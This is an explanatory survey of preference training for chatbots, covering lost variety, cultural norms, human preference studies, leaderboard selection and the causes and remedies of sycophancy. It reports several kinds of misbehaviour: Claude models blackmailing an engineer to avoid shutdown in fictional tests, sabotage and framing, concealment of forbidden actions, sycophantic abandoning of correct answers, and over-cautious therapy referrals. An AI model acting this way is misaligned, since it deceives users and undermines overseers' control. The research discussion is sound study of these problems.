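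| Version of Olmo 3 | Instruction tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which reasons before answering | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, which answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero, reinforcement learning only | None | None | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct went through the same three kinds of training but lost their variety at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that this is because of the training data. Think's example replies came from only two models, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources. The comparison is imperfect because Instruct's developers started from the instruction-tuned version of Think, which had already lost much of its variety. Turning off Think's written reasoning did not restore the variety, so the reasoning format wasn't the cause.

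These results are weak evidence about human annotators, because Olmo 3's preference pairs came from other models and its reinforcement learning used rewards that a computer could check. RLHF is still likely to narrow a chatbot's replies, because its objective shifts probability towards whatever scores highest, such as the showy reply in the three-reply example.

Some of the lost variety had no value because it came from wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38% of the loss remained on one set of programming problems and 83% on tests of following precise instructions. Most of the loss on the instruction tests was therefore a loss of variety among correct answers. They also cite research that found more variety among the high-quality replies of preference-tuned models than among those of other models.

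The trade-off is clearest in stories. The base model's 16 stories amounted to about 6.9 distinct ones, by a measure that counts near-duplicates as one, and those from Think and Instruct to about 2.6. Yet an AI judge preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all the variety but won only about half of their comparisons with the base model. Someone who asks for one bedtime story is therefore better off with a tuned model, and may never notice that other parents are getting much the same story. The loss of variety is easier to see across many people. Karouzos and colleagues cite studies in which people who wrote or brainstormed with chatbots produced more similar texts and ideas. Think also lost 78% of the base model's variety on prompts about contested questions from PRISM.

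### Whose manners a chatbot learns

Social norms reach the model at every stage of training, through annotators' guidelines, the tone of example replies and safety comparisons that mark some requests as improper. Written principles, such as Anthropic's 20,000-word constitution for Claude, make these norms explicit. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discuss on the podcast *Scaling Laws* how Anthropic uses the constitution in both supervised and reinforcement learning.

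Such principles can also change what a model learns from example replies. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a set of principles before tuning them on examples of good behaviour. Two models with identical tuning could end up with different values, depending on which principles the documents discussed. An example of a polite refusal doesn't show whether the assistant refused out of respect for the law, concern for the user or obedience to its developer, but the documents can supply the reason.

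Chatbots also learn social norms from pretraining. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that models trained mostly on English text tend to default to the direct manners of English speakers, so a reply can contain all the usual polite phrases and still be inappropriate. The survey also describes a study in which rude prompts in English, Chinese and Japanese tended to make answers worse, while exaggerated politeness did not reliably improve them.

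In tests, chatbots follow the social norms of some countries better than those of others. *Cultural Compass* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2 Flash, and all three broke norms less often for countries such as the United States, Britain and Sweden than for China or South Korea. How often they broke norms also depended on whether the user mentioned the country. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) finds that models make societies look more alike than they are. It also cites earlier work that found that writing to a model in the local language doesn't necessarily correct its defaults.

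Models can also follow a culture's norms too strictly. In *Whose Norms?* (2026), they often treated rules about privacy, gifts and public courtesy as binding where people made exceptions for comfort or convenience. In one case about a Brazilian queue, the model put social connection ahead of queue order, while the human respondent kept strictly to the order. A chatbot that knows a user's country may therefore apply a stereotype that doesn't fit the user.

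*Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions* (2026) tests whether models can learn cultural norms through repeated encounters. It uses 1,264 scenarios: 359 from Japan, 333 from New Zealand, 242 from Saudi Arabia, 216 from France and 114 from China. In each, the model makes a request of a simulated person with a particular cultural background, who grants it only if the model observes the relevant norms. The model then has further encounters in which to improve. This is closer to what users need than a quiz about customs, but models also play the other person and judge the result, so a high score could reflect agreement between models rather than accurate knowledge of the culture.

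### New situations

Developers can't write examples or collect comparisons for every situation a chatbot will meet. Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models in good conduct mostly through ordinary chat. This had worked well for chatbots, but in fictional tests where the models acted on their own with access to tools, they sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that the chat training had not carried over to these situations and that the models fell back on what they had learned in pretraining, including stories about dangerous AI. Claude behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a different name, which suggests that the training was partly tied to the character called Claude.

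Kutasov and colleagues gave different kinds of extra training to Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved in three tests covering blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Amount of training text | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaves well | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
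| Similar dilemmas in which it also reasons about its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same dilemmas with reasoning | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

In the advice conversations, the user faced the dilemma and the assistant only gave advice, unlike in the tests. Training on these conversations still worked as well as 28 times as much training on dilemmas similar to those in the tests, and the model did best overall on a broader automated audit. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits of such training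 lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Training on dilemmas similar to the tests, by contrast, improved the test scores without improving results on the separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model why an action is right generalizes better than showing it the action. They experimented mainly on Anthropic's small and medium-sized models and warn that their audits can't cover every situation.

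Training one behavior can also change others unintentionally, as when training for warmer replies led to more factual errors. OpenAI cites research in which models that learned to write insecure code also gave harmful advice and behaved deceptively. The company also warns that models that appear aligned in training and internal tests may not stay that way in use.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is less encouraging than Kutasov and colleagues about how far good conduct spreads. Writing seven months later for another team at Anthropic, Lindsey says that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow settings. This is a team's general assessment rather than the result of one experiment, but it draws on investigations of real misconduct, including attacks on outside computer systems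 and attempts to hide forbidden actions. It is also compatible with the earlier results, in which most of the training on similar dilemmas did not generalise but training on a small set of carefully written advice did. Anthropic had applied the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* to every model it released from Opus 4.5 onwards, so they evidently did not fully solve the problem of poor generalisation. Lindsey's team has now made studying how training generalises one of its priorities.

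## Whether people prefer tuned chatbots

People usually prefer a tuned chatbot to the base model behind it. The best-controlled evidence comes from paid annotators, because researchers can show them replies from models that differ only in their training. Studies of people pursuing their own goals come closer to measuring real satisfaction, but most compare finished products, which also differ in their base models, interfaces and speed.

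### InstructGPT against GPT-3

Ouyang and colleagues kept GPT-3's architecture when they tuned it to make InstructGPT, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the tuning. Annotators judged replies to requests from customers whose data the researchers had kept out of training. The table shows how often the annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model to other versions of GPT-3, all with 175 billion parameters.

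| Compared with | InstructGPT preferred | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% | All of the tuning |
| GPT-3 with example prompts | 71% | What tuning adds to good prompting |
| GPT-3 with instruction tuning only | 73.4% | What RLHF adds to instruction tuning |
| GPT-3 tuned on FLAN data | 78% | RLHF and a different choice of examples |
| GPT-3 tuned on T0 data | 79% | RLHF and a different choice of examples |

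Annotators even preferred the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the full-sized GPT-3.

Example prompts took GPT-3 roughly halfway to InstructGPT. InstructGPT's win rate fell from 85% to 71% against GPT-3 with these prompts, and under the Bradley-Terry model, a 71% win rate implies a score gap about half as large as an 85% win rate does. To find a strong prompt, two of the researchers each spent an hour searching, and the team kept the one whose replies the reward model scored highest.

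Only the 73.4% figure separates the effect of RLHF from that of instruction tuning. Against the same instruction-tuned baseline, the FLAN-tuned model won 29.8% of comparisons and the T0-tuned model won 26.8%. Each had trained on about a million examples, but mostly of tasks that OpenAI's customers rarely requested.

Customers had written the test requests for earlier InstructGPT models, which could have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. The researchers therefore repeated the test with requests customers had sent to GPT-3, and the results changed little. A second group of annotators, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT about as often as the first group. Reward models also predicted the choices of annotators they had not learned from with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for annotators they had. The preference was therefore not limited to the people who supplied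 the data. But OpenAI hired both groups through the same companies, and neither group had sent the requests.

InstructGPT's other results were mixed. It invented less information and was better at keeping to explicit limits, such as a maximum of two paragraphs. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the larger versions gave more answers that were both true and informative, but the smallest did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

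When the prompt asked for a respectful reply, InstructGPT produced about a quarter fewer toxic replies than GPT-3. Without that request the two were about equally toxic, and when the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. Tuning had made the model better at following instructions, including instructions to be toxic. Tuning did not reduce bias on two standard tests.

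On the toxicity prompts, the version with instruction tuning alone was the least toxic, and annotators liked it least. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it gave very short or broken replies. A safer model can therefore lose a preference test for reasons unrelated to safety.

### Conversations rated as they happen

InstructGPT's annotators had to guess what a stranger wanted. Bai and colleagues' annotators judged replies in their own conversations with the model, so they knew what they had asked for and could see whether the model followed the conversation.

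Bai and colleagues converted the choices into Elo scores, a rating system best known from chess. Elo is the Bradley-Terry model in different units, and one point on a reward model's scale equals about 174 Elo points. A model with a 100-point Elo lead wins 64% of comparisons, and one with a 200-point lead wins 76%.

Annotators preferred the RLHF models to the starting model used for RLHF training. Researchers had already trained that starting model to behave as if a set of example conversations always preceded the user's message. The comparison therefore shows what RLHF adds to a model that already responds like an assistant, rather than to a plain base model.

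Bai and colleagues also tested whether it helps to collect new comparisons as the model improves. They trained one model on 44,000 comparisons of replies from early models. They trained another on an equally large set, a third of which came from the latest RLHF models and another third from best-of-N selection. With all other settings the same, annotators clearly preferred the second model. Better models may not be the only reason the newer data was better, since Bai and colleagues think their annotators probably also improved over the project.

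In a further test, professional writers composed ideal conversations between a person and an assistant. Annotators preferred the reply of the model trained to be helpful and harmless over the writer's reply 56% of the time. They preferred the reply of a model trained only to be helpful 51% of the time, although that model had done better in other tests of helpfulness. Bai and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from these results. Many of the writers' questions were easy and vague, such as a request to explain all about fracking, and few had answers of much practical use.

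Rating replies live also didn't lead annotators to check facts reliably. They often preferred replies with broken web links, which are about the easiest kind of falsehood to catch. They agreed with the researchers' own choices only about 63% of the time, and some 20 people supplied about 80% of the data. They were also paid to invent requests, so a useless answer didn't affect them.

Training on preferences about harmful requests could also make a chatbot's replies to other users worse. Some earlier models recommended therapy or professional help whenever a person expressed any displeasure. In the data on harmful requests, annotators had picked the more harmful of two replies, so the model learned what to avoid but had few examples of thoughtful refusals to learn from. Extreme caution was the easiest way to score highly. Bai and colleagues partly corrected this by using more requests for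 ordinary help during reinforcement learning.

Their larger models lost little ability when trained to win annotators' approval. With 13 or 52 billion parameters, the RLHF models did better than their base models on nearly all the standard tests when given no worked examples. The small RLHF models did worse than their base models. Ouyang and colleagues saw losses even at 175 billion parameters, so size alone doesn't determine whether RLHF weakens some of a model's skills.

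### Votes in a public arena

On the website Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, members of the public type requests of their own and see replies from two unnamed models. They can continue the conversation before voting for either model, a tie or "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out that a model's reputation can't influence the result, because the site reveals the names only after the vote. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe the first 240,000 votes and report that visitors' choices agreed well with those of expert raters.

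The site fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes and ranks the chatbots by the resulting scores. It can compare two chatbots that were never paired, provided that both were paired with some of the same opponents. The scores are relative, so they wouldn't change if every chatbot improved by the same amount. A vote for A also doesn't mean that the visitor was happy with A, because visitors can record dissatisfaction directly only by choosing "both are bad".

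Visitors may also become harder to please. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* uses the arena to study this, since visitors judge many of the same fixed models over months. Bai and colleagues found that their Elo scores were closer together than in an earlier experiment, and suggested as one possible reason that their annotators had grown used to better models.

Voters can favour a reply for its length or layout, and a statistician can correct for this by adding style to the formula:

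$$
P(A\succ B)=\sigma\big(s_A-s_B+\gamma\,(z_A-z_B)\big)
$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the chatbots' corrected scores, $z_A$ and $z_B$ measure a feature of their replies, such as length, and $\gamma$ is the effect of that feature on votes across the whole arena. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, a lead of about 70 Elo points. If A's extra length alone would give it a 55% win rate in an otherwise even match, length accounts for 35 of those points, leaving a corrected lead of 35.

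The correction can remove too much. Longer replies may win partly because they contain more useful information, and the formula doesn't distinguish that information from padding. It also doesn't adjust for confident mistakes unless someone checks the facts and adds accuracy as a feature.

Arena scores are weak evidence about the effect of tuning, because the chatbots also differ in size, base model and much else. The earlier example of Starling Beta, which rose ten places after further RLHF, is more informative because the change was in the training. Researchers can also use the arena's format for a controlled test. In *HAL* (2026), people chatted with two models side by side, and the models included a Qwen model before and after extra training to sound human. Across 326 comparisons, the extra training made the model seem more human. But the participants played fictional clinicians, and the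 researchers asked which model felt more human, not which was more useful.

### Picking the best of many versions

A high arena ranking is valuable publicity, so developers have a reason to optimise for it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that the site let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they chose. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most. The paper's most extreme case is a company that tested 27 versions. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points, enough to turn an even match into a 64% win rate. The researchers also entered their own models in the real arena and found that submitting several versions could help even when the versions were identical.

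If the versions are identical, the best one scores higher only by luck. A score based on 2,000 votes against equally strong opponents has a standard error of about 8 points, so the best of ten identical models would score about 12 points too high on average. A gain of 100 points would require far fewer votes or real differences between the versions. According to The Decoder, the critics think versions often differ in ability.

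In its reply, Arena argues that the selection bias "vanishes rapidly". That is reasonable if a model's high score came from luck, because new votes after its release will pull the score back down. The argument doesn't apply to a version that really does win more votes. Choosing that version is a form of best-of-N selection, with the arena's visitors in place of the reward model, and it favours whatever those visitors like, which may include length or confidence.

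In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena said it had had rules for pre-release testing since March 2024. It promised to state explicitly that every developer may test several versions and to mark retired models more clearly. Its critics had asked it to go further by limiting the number of versions and permanently publishing every version's result. Equal permission without a limit still favours companies that can afford to build many versions.

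### People with a task to finish

A vote shows which reply someone preferred, but not whether it helped them do anything. Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) measured both in *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*. They recruited crowd workers for five tasks and gave them one of four models. Two of these, Davinci and TextDavinci, were GPT-3 before and after instruction tuning, so comparing them nearly isolates the effect of that tuning. The study doesn't test RLHF separately.

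| Task | Participants' opinion out of 5, tuned and untuned | Result, tuned and untuned |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Helpfulness: 4.60 and 3.52 | Correct answers: 69% and 48% |
| Crosswords | Helpfulness: 3.14 and 1.92 | Correct letters: 63% and 55% |
| Correcting summaries | Helpfulness: 4.20 and 3.80 | Words changed: 12.4 and 14.2 |
| Writing metaphors | Satisfaction: 4.42 and 4.33 | Approval by outside judges: 78% and 88% |
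| Conversation about everyday situations | Would talk to it again: 4.09 and 3.80 | Not measured |

Only three of these differences are too large to be chance: both of those for multiple-choice questions, and the perceived helpfulness on crosswords.

The multiple-choice questions provide the best evidence that tuning helps people as well as pleasing them. Participants who used the tuned model got more answers right, took less time and sent fewer messages. Part of the benefit was that they could ask their questions directly. Some participants with the untuned model found that typing the start of a sentence, such as "cancer is caused by", and letting the model finish it worked better than asking a question.

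On the crosswords, participants rated the larger tuned model more helpful on all five puzzles, but it significantly improved their accuracy on only one. On another puzzle, from *The New York Times*, people using either of the two tuned models did worse than the other participants. The smaller tuned model had the lowest accuracy overall, yet participants found it easier and more enjoyable to use than the untuned GPT-3. When someone asked it who won the 2018 World Cup, it wrongly named the United States. Lee and colleagues suggest that people mistook fluent, confident misinformation for help.

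Outside judges also sometimes valued different things than participants did. They rated the smaller tuned model's summaries as the most accurate and relevant among the four models, probably because it copied long stretches of the original article. But participants who had to improve the summaries edited that model's more than any other's.

In conversation, the tuned model made more sense and seemed to grasp social situations better, but its replies were less specific to what the person had said. When the researchers sampled five replies to "I have a cat", the tuned model asked for the cat's name every time. The untuned model's replies were more varied, though one was "This sentence is false." Participants marked few replies as putting them off talking to the model again, and the number was the same for both models.

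These were old models, and the participants were paid to do tasks they hadn't chosen. Lee and colleagues thought that later chatbots, designed for conversation, might have narrowed the gap between test scores and usefulness. They also mention that ChatGPT gained a million users within five days of launch. This is strong evidence that people wanted the product, but its training may not have been the reason, because ChatGPT was also free and had a simple chat window.

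### Complaints about voice assistants

In *Putting HUMANS first*, Gan, Held and Yang (2026) studied newer systems in spoken conversation. Each of 776 participants talked for up to ten minutes with one of seven voice assistants and then rated it. Most had a goal, such as booking a flight in a simulated system, and the rest talked about whatever they liked.

Overall satisfaction correlated most strongly with how effectively people thought the assistant had helped with the task (0.78) and with the quality of its answers (0.77). It correlated less strongly with how natural the assistant sounded (0.63). Each person gave all these ratings at the same time, so a generally good impression may have raised them together.

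The written and recorded comments seem to suggest the opposite. Of the 741 people who commented, 621 expressed some dissatisfaction or suggested an improvement. Of these, 352 (56.7%) mentioned robotic speech, stilted conversation or too many words, which is just under half of everyone who commented. Only 4.7% of the 621 complained of incorrect or unreliable information.

The comments and the ratings can both be right. One participant found the answers reasonable but thought the assistant sounded as if it were reading from a book. People readily notice such faults and mention them when asked for feedback, even if they care more about getting the job done. Wrong information is harder to notice, so the small number of complaints about it doesn't show that the assistants were accurate.

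The study can't separate the effects of tuning from those of the rest of the product. A robotic voice may come from the text-to-speech software, whereas wordiness is more plausibly a result of how developers tuned the model. GPT-4o-mini scored 4.51 out of 6 for overall satisfaction when separate software handled the speech, while the version that processes audio directly scored 3.69. The audio version ranked sixth of the seven, even though it drew few complaints about wordiness.

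### Satisfied users and unfinished tasks

The study that looks most closely at people's own goals is a small pilot. In *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) argue that annotators can prefer a reply that the person who asked for it can't use. To find such cases, they built a browser extension that links a ChatGPT conversation to the user's account of its purpose and outcome. Over two weeks, 26 students used it to report on conversations they thought worth reflecting on, and the researchers could analyse 194 of these.

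The students gave an average rating of 4.19 out of 5, and about 80% of the conversations received a 4 or a 5. The researchers counted 45 of the 194 conversations (23.1%) as failures because the student's rating or comment showed that the student had not achieved the goal. These failures still had an average rating of 3.02. One student needed 16 follow-up exchanges and found about 10% of the content inaccurate, but still gave the conversation a 4.

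Since the students chose which conversations to report, the true failure rate could be higher or lower. They all used ChatGPT, so the study can't show whether an untuned model, or one tuned differently, would have failed more often. It does show that an average rating can leave out a lot about how individual conversations went.

Students gave an average rating of 2.80 when ChatGPT had misunderstood the request and 3.57 when it had made a factual error. Ojewale and colleagues think some students noticed only part of the error, so they treat their count of seven factual failures as a minimum. A student who noticed nothing wrong would have had no reason to report a failure.

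## Why training on preferences produces agreement with the user

Researchers call a chatbot sycophantic when it tells users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. Users are probably least likely to notice a mistake when it matches what they already believed. Training on preferences can make a chatbot sycophantic because annotators sometimes choose an agreeable reply over a correct one, and training then makes such replies more common. But this doesn't always happen, and recent models differ greatly in how often they agree with users who are wrong.

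### Forms of sycophancy

Suppose a tenant wrongly tells a chatbot that local law always requires a landlord who returns a deposit late to pay back double. A sycophantic chatbot might base its advice on this mistake. It might state the real rule but abandon it when the tenant asks, "Are you sure?" Or it might praise the tenant's plan to withhold next month's rent, which could get the tenant evicted.

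*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found similar behaviour in GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Meta's LLaMA 2 and two versions of Claude. GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest rice producer of 2020, then apologised and switched to India when the user questioned the answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. When users tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much as 27%. The assistants also gave warmer feedback on poems, arguments and mathematical solutions that users said they liked or had written, and harsher feedback on ones they said they disliked.

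In the clearest case, the user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet. The assistants often analysed the poem under the wrong name, although every assistant could name the real poet when asked, so more knowledge alone wouldn't have fixed the problem.

Sycophancy need not involve a factual claim. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the term social sycophancy for excessive approval of a user's actions, views or self-image. In the paper's example, a user says "I think I did something wrong" and the model answers "You did what's right for you", which contradicts the user but still flatters them.

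Agreement can also be the right response. A tenant who has the deadline right should be told so, and one who feels cheated may need sympathy before advice. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts only inappropriate agreement, in which a model validates a claim, preference or self-assessment that it should have corrected, qualified or resisted. A reply can do this without stating agreement, for example by leaving out the risk of eviction.

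### What annotators and reward models favour

To find out whether human judgments encourage sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 of the comparisons that Anthropic had collected to train a helpful assistant. GPT-4 described how the two replies in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. A statistical model used these features to predict which reply the annotator had chosen. It was right on 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

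With other features held equal, annotators somewhat favoured replies that matched the user's beliefs and preferences. This match was consistently among the best predictors of which reply they chose, though not always the strongest. No single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and annotators also favoured truthful replies. The comparisons therefore rewarded both truthfulness and agreement, which conflict only when the user is wrong.

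The researchers studied that conflict using 266 common misconceptions. They paired replies that corrected the user with persuasive ones that agreed, and scored them with the reward model used to train Claude 2. The agreeing reply beat a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually lost to a correction that explained the mistake, but for the hardest misconceptions it still won 45% of the time. Crowd workers also preferred the explained corrections overall, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These workers had no internet access, and they were not the people who held the false beliefs, so they had no personal reason to defend them. The researchers deliberately made the test hard by choosing each agreeing reply from 4,096 attempts for its high score.

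Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked at more data and found a weaker pattern. They had an AI grader rate how much replies in three public datasets validated the user, then compared those ratings with people's preferences. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more validating reply than the less validating one.

| Dataset | Who compared the replies | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
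|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | Crowd workers playing the user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to the site | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement appears where the user is right, which is what a developer would want. This counts against the explanation that people just like flattery and teach it to chatbots. But the arena's visitors favoured validation most strongly when someone's moral or interpersonal claim was invalid, while the Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured resistance. The results evidently depend a lot on who judges and what they are asked to do. Unlike the results of Sharma's analysis, these gaps aren't adjusted for other qualities of the replies, so some of the more validating replies may have won because they were clearer or more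 complete.

Even when agreeing with users in the training data is appropriate, it can cause problems later. If those users are mostly right, a reward model may learn to score agreement highly in general, including when a user is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but didn't train any models on the three datasets to test it.

### How optimisation amplifies agreement

The exact solution to the RLHF objective, which weights each reply by $e^{r/\beta}$, shows what happens next. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* applies this to requests in which the user holds a false belief, and sorts the possible replies into those that agree and those that correct. If $p$ is the share of agreeing replies before optimisation and $p'$ the share afterwards, the result amounts to

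$$
\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid\text{agrees}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid\text{corrects}\big]}
$$

where each average covers the reference model's replies of that kind. Agreement becomes more common exactly when the last fraction is greater than 1.

Suppose 30% of the reference model's replies accept the tenant's imaginary rule about double deposits. Suppose also that every agreeing reply scores 1.0 and every correcting reply scores 0.5. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that gap means annotators choose the agreeing reply only 62% of the time. With a beta of 0.5, training multiplies the odds of agreement by $e$, about 2.7, which raises the share of agreeing replies from 30% to about 54%. With a beta of 0.25, the share reaches 76%. A modest bias among annotators can become a much stronger tendency in the chatbot.

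The result also depends on how often the reference model already agrees with the user. If it accepted the rule in only 2% of its replies, the same reward gap and a beta of 0.5 would raise that to 5%. When a model is nearly always right whatever the user believes, there is little agreement for optimisation to amplify.

Average scores can mislead a developer who is checking whether training will increase agreement. If nine in ten agreeing replies score 0 and the tenth, an especially charming one, scores 2, their average is 0.2, well below the 0.5 for corrections. Mild optimisation, with a beta of 2, then reduces agreement slightly, from 30% to 28%. But stronger optimisation, with a beta of 0.5, raises it to 50% because the charming replies become much more common.

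*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* also traces the reward gap to the annotators. Only comparisons between an agreeing reply and a correcting one can create the gap. It depends on the average log-odds that annotators prefer the agreeing reply, so a few lopsided comparisons can outweigh many close ones. If annotators prefer the agreeing reply 60% of the time in nine pairs and 1% of the time in a tenth, corrections receive the higher average reward. Even annotators who favour neither side of a debate may prefer the reply that supports the user's side, so a dataset balanced between opposing views can still teach agreement.

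Annotators might prefer replies that agree with a user's mistake because agreement seems kinder, or because they share the mistake. If shared mistakes are an important reason, sycophancy should be worse when people judge replies to their own requests. The researchers conjecture this but don't test it. It would be an awkward result, because people who judge their own conversations have the advantage of knowing what they meant to ask.

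### How often the reward favours agreement

The formula gives the condition under which agreement will grow, but not how often real reward models meet it. To measure this, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* adds a user's wrong answer or an "are you sure?" challenge to factual questions. For each resulting prompt, a model was instructed to write 64 replies that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models then scored all 128.

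The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged an answer than when the user suggested one. The user was mistaken in every prompt, and the replies were written for the test, so the figure is weak evidence of how often the problem occurs in ordinary conversations.

To check whether the measured gap predicted behaviour, the researchers then applied best-of-N selection to an instruction-tuned chatbot. Choosing from more replies made the selected one more likely to agree with the user where the reward favoured agreement, and less likely where it favoured correction. A version of the chatbot trained with PPO agreed with mistaken users more often overall than the instruction-tuned version.

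This fits the mixed results that Sharma and colleagues reported for Claude 2's reward model. Using it to select the best of up to 32 replies made an earlier Claude model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or wrong attribution. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model came to give more biased feedback and to repeat users' wrong attributions more often. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so pretraining and instruction tuning probably contributed, but a reward model that strongly favoured correction should have trained it out.

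### Large differences between newer models

Later models show that a high rate of sycophancy is avoidable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages designed to draw out unwarranted agreement. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, with some of the Claude models close to zero. The models differ in far more than their preference training, so we can't determine from this comparison which change lowered the rate.

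A very low score doesn't prove good judgment either. The test used only claims that were false, contested or impossible to verify, so a chatbot that argued with everybody would do well on it. That chatbot would also frustrate a tenant who was right about the law.

The models agreed most often with users who seemed least open to disagreement, at an average rate of 34.2% across the 14 models, compared with 14.0% for users who clearly welcomed other views. Users who most need correction may therefore be less likely than others to get it.

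Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. Agreement rose in all 14 models, by 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect, and the user's own profile had less effect when a long technical conversation separated it from the message. The profiles were synthetic and much tidier than what a chatbot would remember about a real person, so the size of the effect in everyday use could be quite different.

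### Changing the reward

The most direct remedy is to subtract something from the reward when a reply agrees with a false belief. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* derives the smallest penalty that stops optimisation from increasing agreement:

$$
\lambda=\max\left(0,\ \beta\log\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid\text{agrees}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid\text{corrects}\big]}\right)
$$

In the first example, with a beta of 0.5, the penalty is 0.5. Subtracting it brings the agreeing replies level with the corrections and keeps the share of agreement at 30%. Of all the policies that don't increase agreement, the resulting one is closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced, so it should keep most of RLHF's other benefits. A separate penalty for every request would be impractical, so the researchers also derive a single one for all requests that contain a false belief. They prove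 these results but haven't trained a chatbot with the penalty. Earlier work they cite reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward during best-of-N selection.

The penalty also does not reduce the original 30%. A developer would need a larger penalty or a better starting model to get below that.

Detecting agreement reliably is the harder problem. Users often imply a belief without stating it, and a reply can endorse the belief by what it leaves out. Even people find this difficult to judge. In the preprint version of Cheng's study, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), two trained annotators agreed with each other 84% of the time when they only had to separate explicit approval from its absence, but 49% of the time when they also had to distinguish implicit approval from neutrality. A detector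 also has to identify when the user is wrong, or it will penalise the chatbot for agreeing with users who are right. A chatbot trained against the detector may also learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

An easier option is to give the existing reward model better instructions. Sharma and colleagues began each conversation with a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant promised them. Replies selected with this version were less sycophantic, but a hypothetical reward model that always ranked truthful replies higher did much better than either version. On the hardest misconceptions, when the reward models selected from 4,096 replies by a deliberately sycophantic model, about 75% of the replies chosen by the ordinary reward model were sycophantic, compared with about 25% for the ideal one.

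Replacing annotators with AI judges doesn't reliably solve the problem, because somebody still has to tell the judge what to reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading rubrics for 20 attractive values, including supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. Under the social harmony rubric, replies scored higher if they "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small Llama model under each rubric, and again under a rubric for the opposite value. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the original rubrics and 36.9% with the opposite ones, and the gap had widened throughout training. However, they had searched for values likely to cause this problem. Among 20 values picked at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. Developers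 should check whether their rubrics reward agreement, but the experiment doesn't suggest that every AI judge teaches flattery.

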